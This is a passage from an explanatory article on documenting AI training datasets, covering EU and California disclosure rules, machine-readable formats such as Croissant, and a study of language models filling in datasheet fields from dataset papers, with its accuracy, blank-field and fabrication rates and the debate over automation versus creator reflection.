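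Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare, including, where relevant, "datasheets" that describe the training data, its origin, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The Act does not prescribe the 57 questions, and this documentation is for regulators, not the public. Under a separate rule, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. In California, a law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. Developers don't have to disclose whether anyone consented or which uses would be unwise, and one summary can cover many datasets,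 so readers learn much less about each one than they would from a datasheet.

### Writing by hand or extracting by machine

Croissant puts each fact in a fixed field. A search tool can, for example, use the licence field to list every dataset that permits commercial use, which is much harder to do with prose. The large platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format. In December 2023 Wortman Vaughan, one of the original datasheet authors, published *Open Datasheets* with seven colleagues. *Open Datasheets* also proposes machine-readable documentation for open datasets.

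Hugging Face can already work out some fields, such as column names, from the data files. The rest usually has to come from the creators or from a paper about the dataset. Arda and colleagues argue that people cannot keep up with this work by hand, since the site has more than 500,000 public datasets and gained over 32,000 a month in 2025. The argument is strong for existing undocumented datasets, whose creators may have moved on, but weaker for new ones, because each has a creator who could spend a few hours documenting it.

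The team tested 24 systems that read a dataset paper and fill in the 30 fields. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper once, scored 0.709 out of 1 on 88 test papers. Systems that used the same model but split the task into several steps did worse. They left blank 10.9% to 14.8% of the responsible AI fields that the papers covered, compared with 2.4% for the single reading. Stronger models have come out since, so current systems would probably score higher.

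When human reviewers checked drafts by an earlier model, 43.0% of the faults they recorded were incomplete answers and only 9.7% were fabrications. Because the reviewers were correcting a draft rather than starting from scratch, the team could not rule out that they were too ready to accept what the model had written. Dataset creators who check an automatically generated datasheet could easily do the same.

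Better models will not be able to extract information that a paper omits. In the 102 papers that people checked, 27.7% of the fields had no answer in the paper, so the right response was to leave them blank. Only the creators could have filled them in. Gebru and colleagues also want people to write datasheets themselves because doing so prompts reflection, and extraction comes too late for that.

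Appel takes a middle position on automation. Fully automatic documentation often contains errors and biases, so Appel prefers tools that work through the questions with the dataset's creator, but considers a flawed automatic document better than none. The practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted as much automation as possible. The researchers did not fully endorse this wish, because it conflicts with the aim of making creators reflect. They recommended building documentation into the tools teams already use, adapting the questions automatically to the type of dataset, and adding more explicit prompts to think about harm.

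Software could reasonably fill in a dataset's size, format and licence and leave the creators to describe its purpose, consent and unsuitable uses. But creators already write least about the risks, so if a tool supplies everything else, the datasheet may look almost finished before anyone has thought about the risks.
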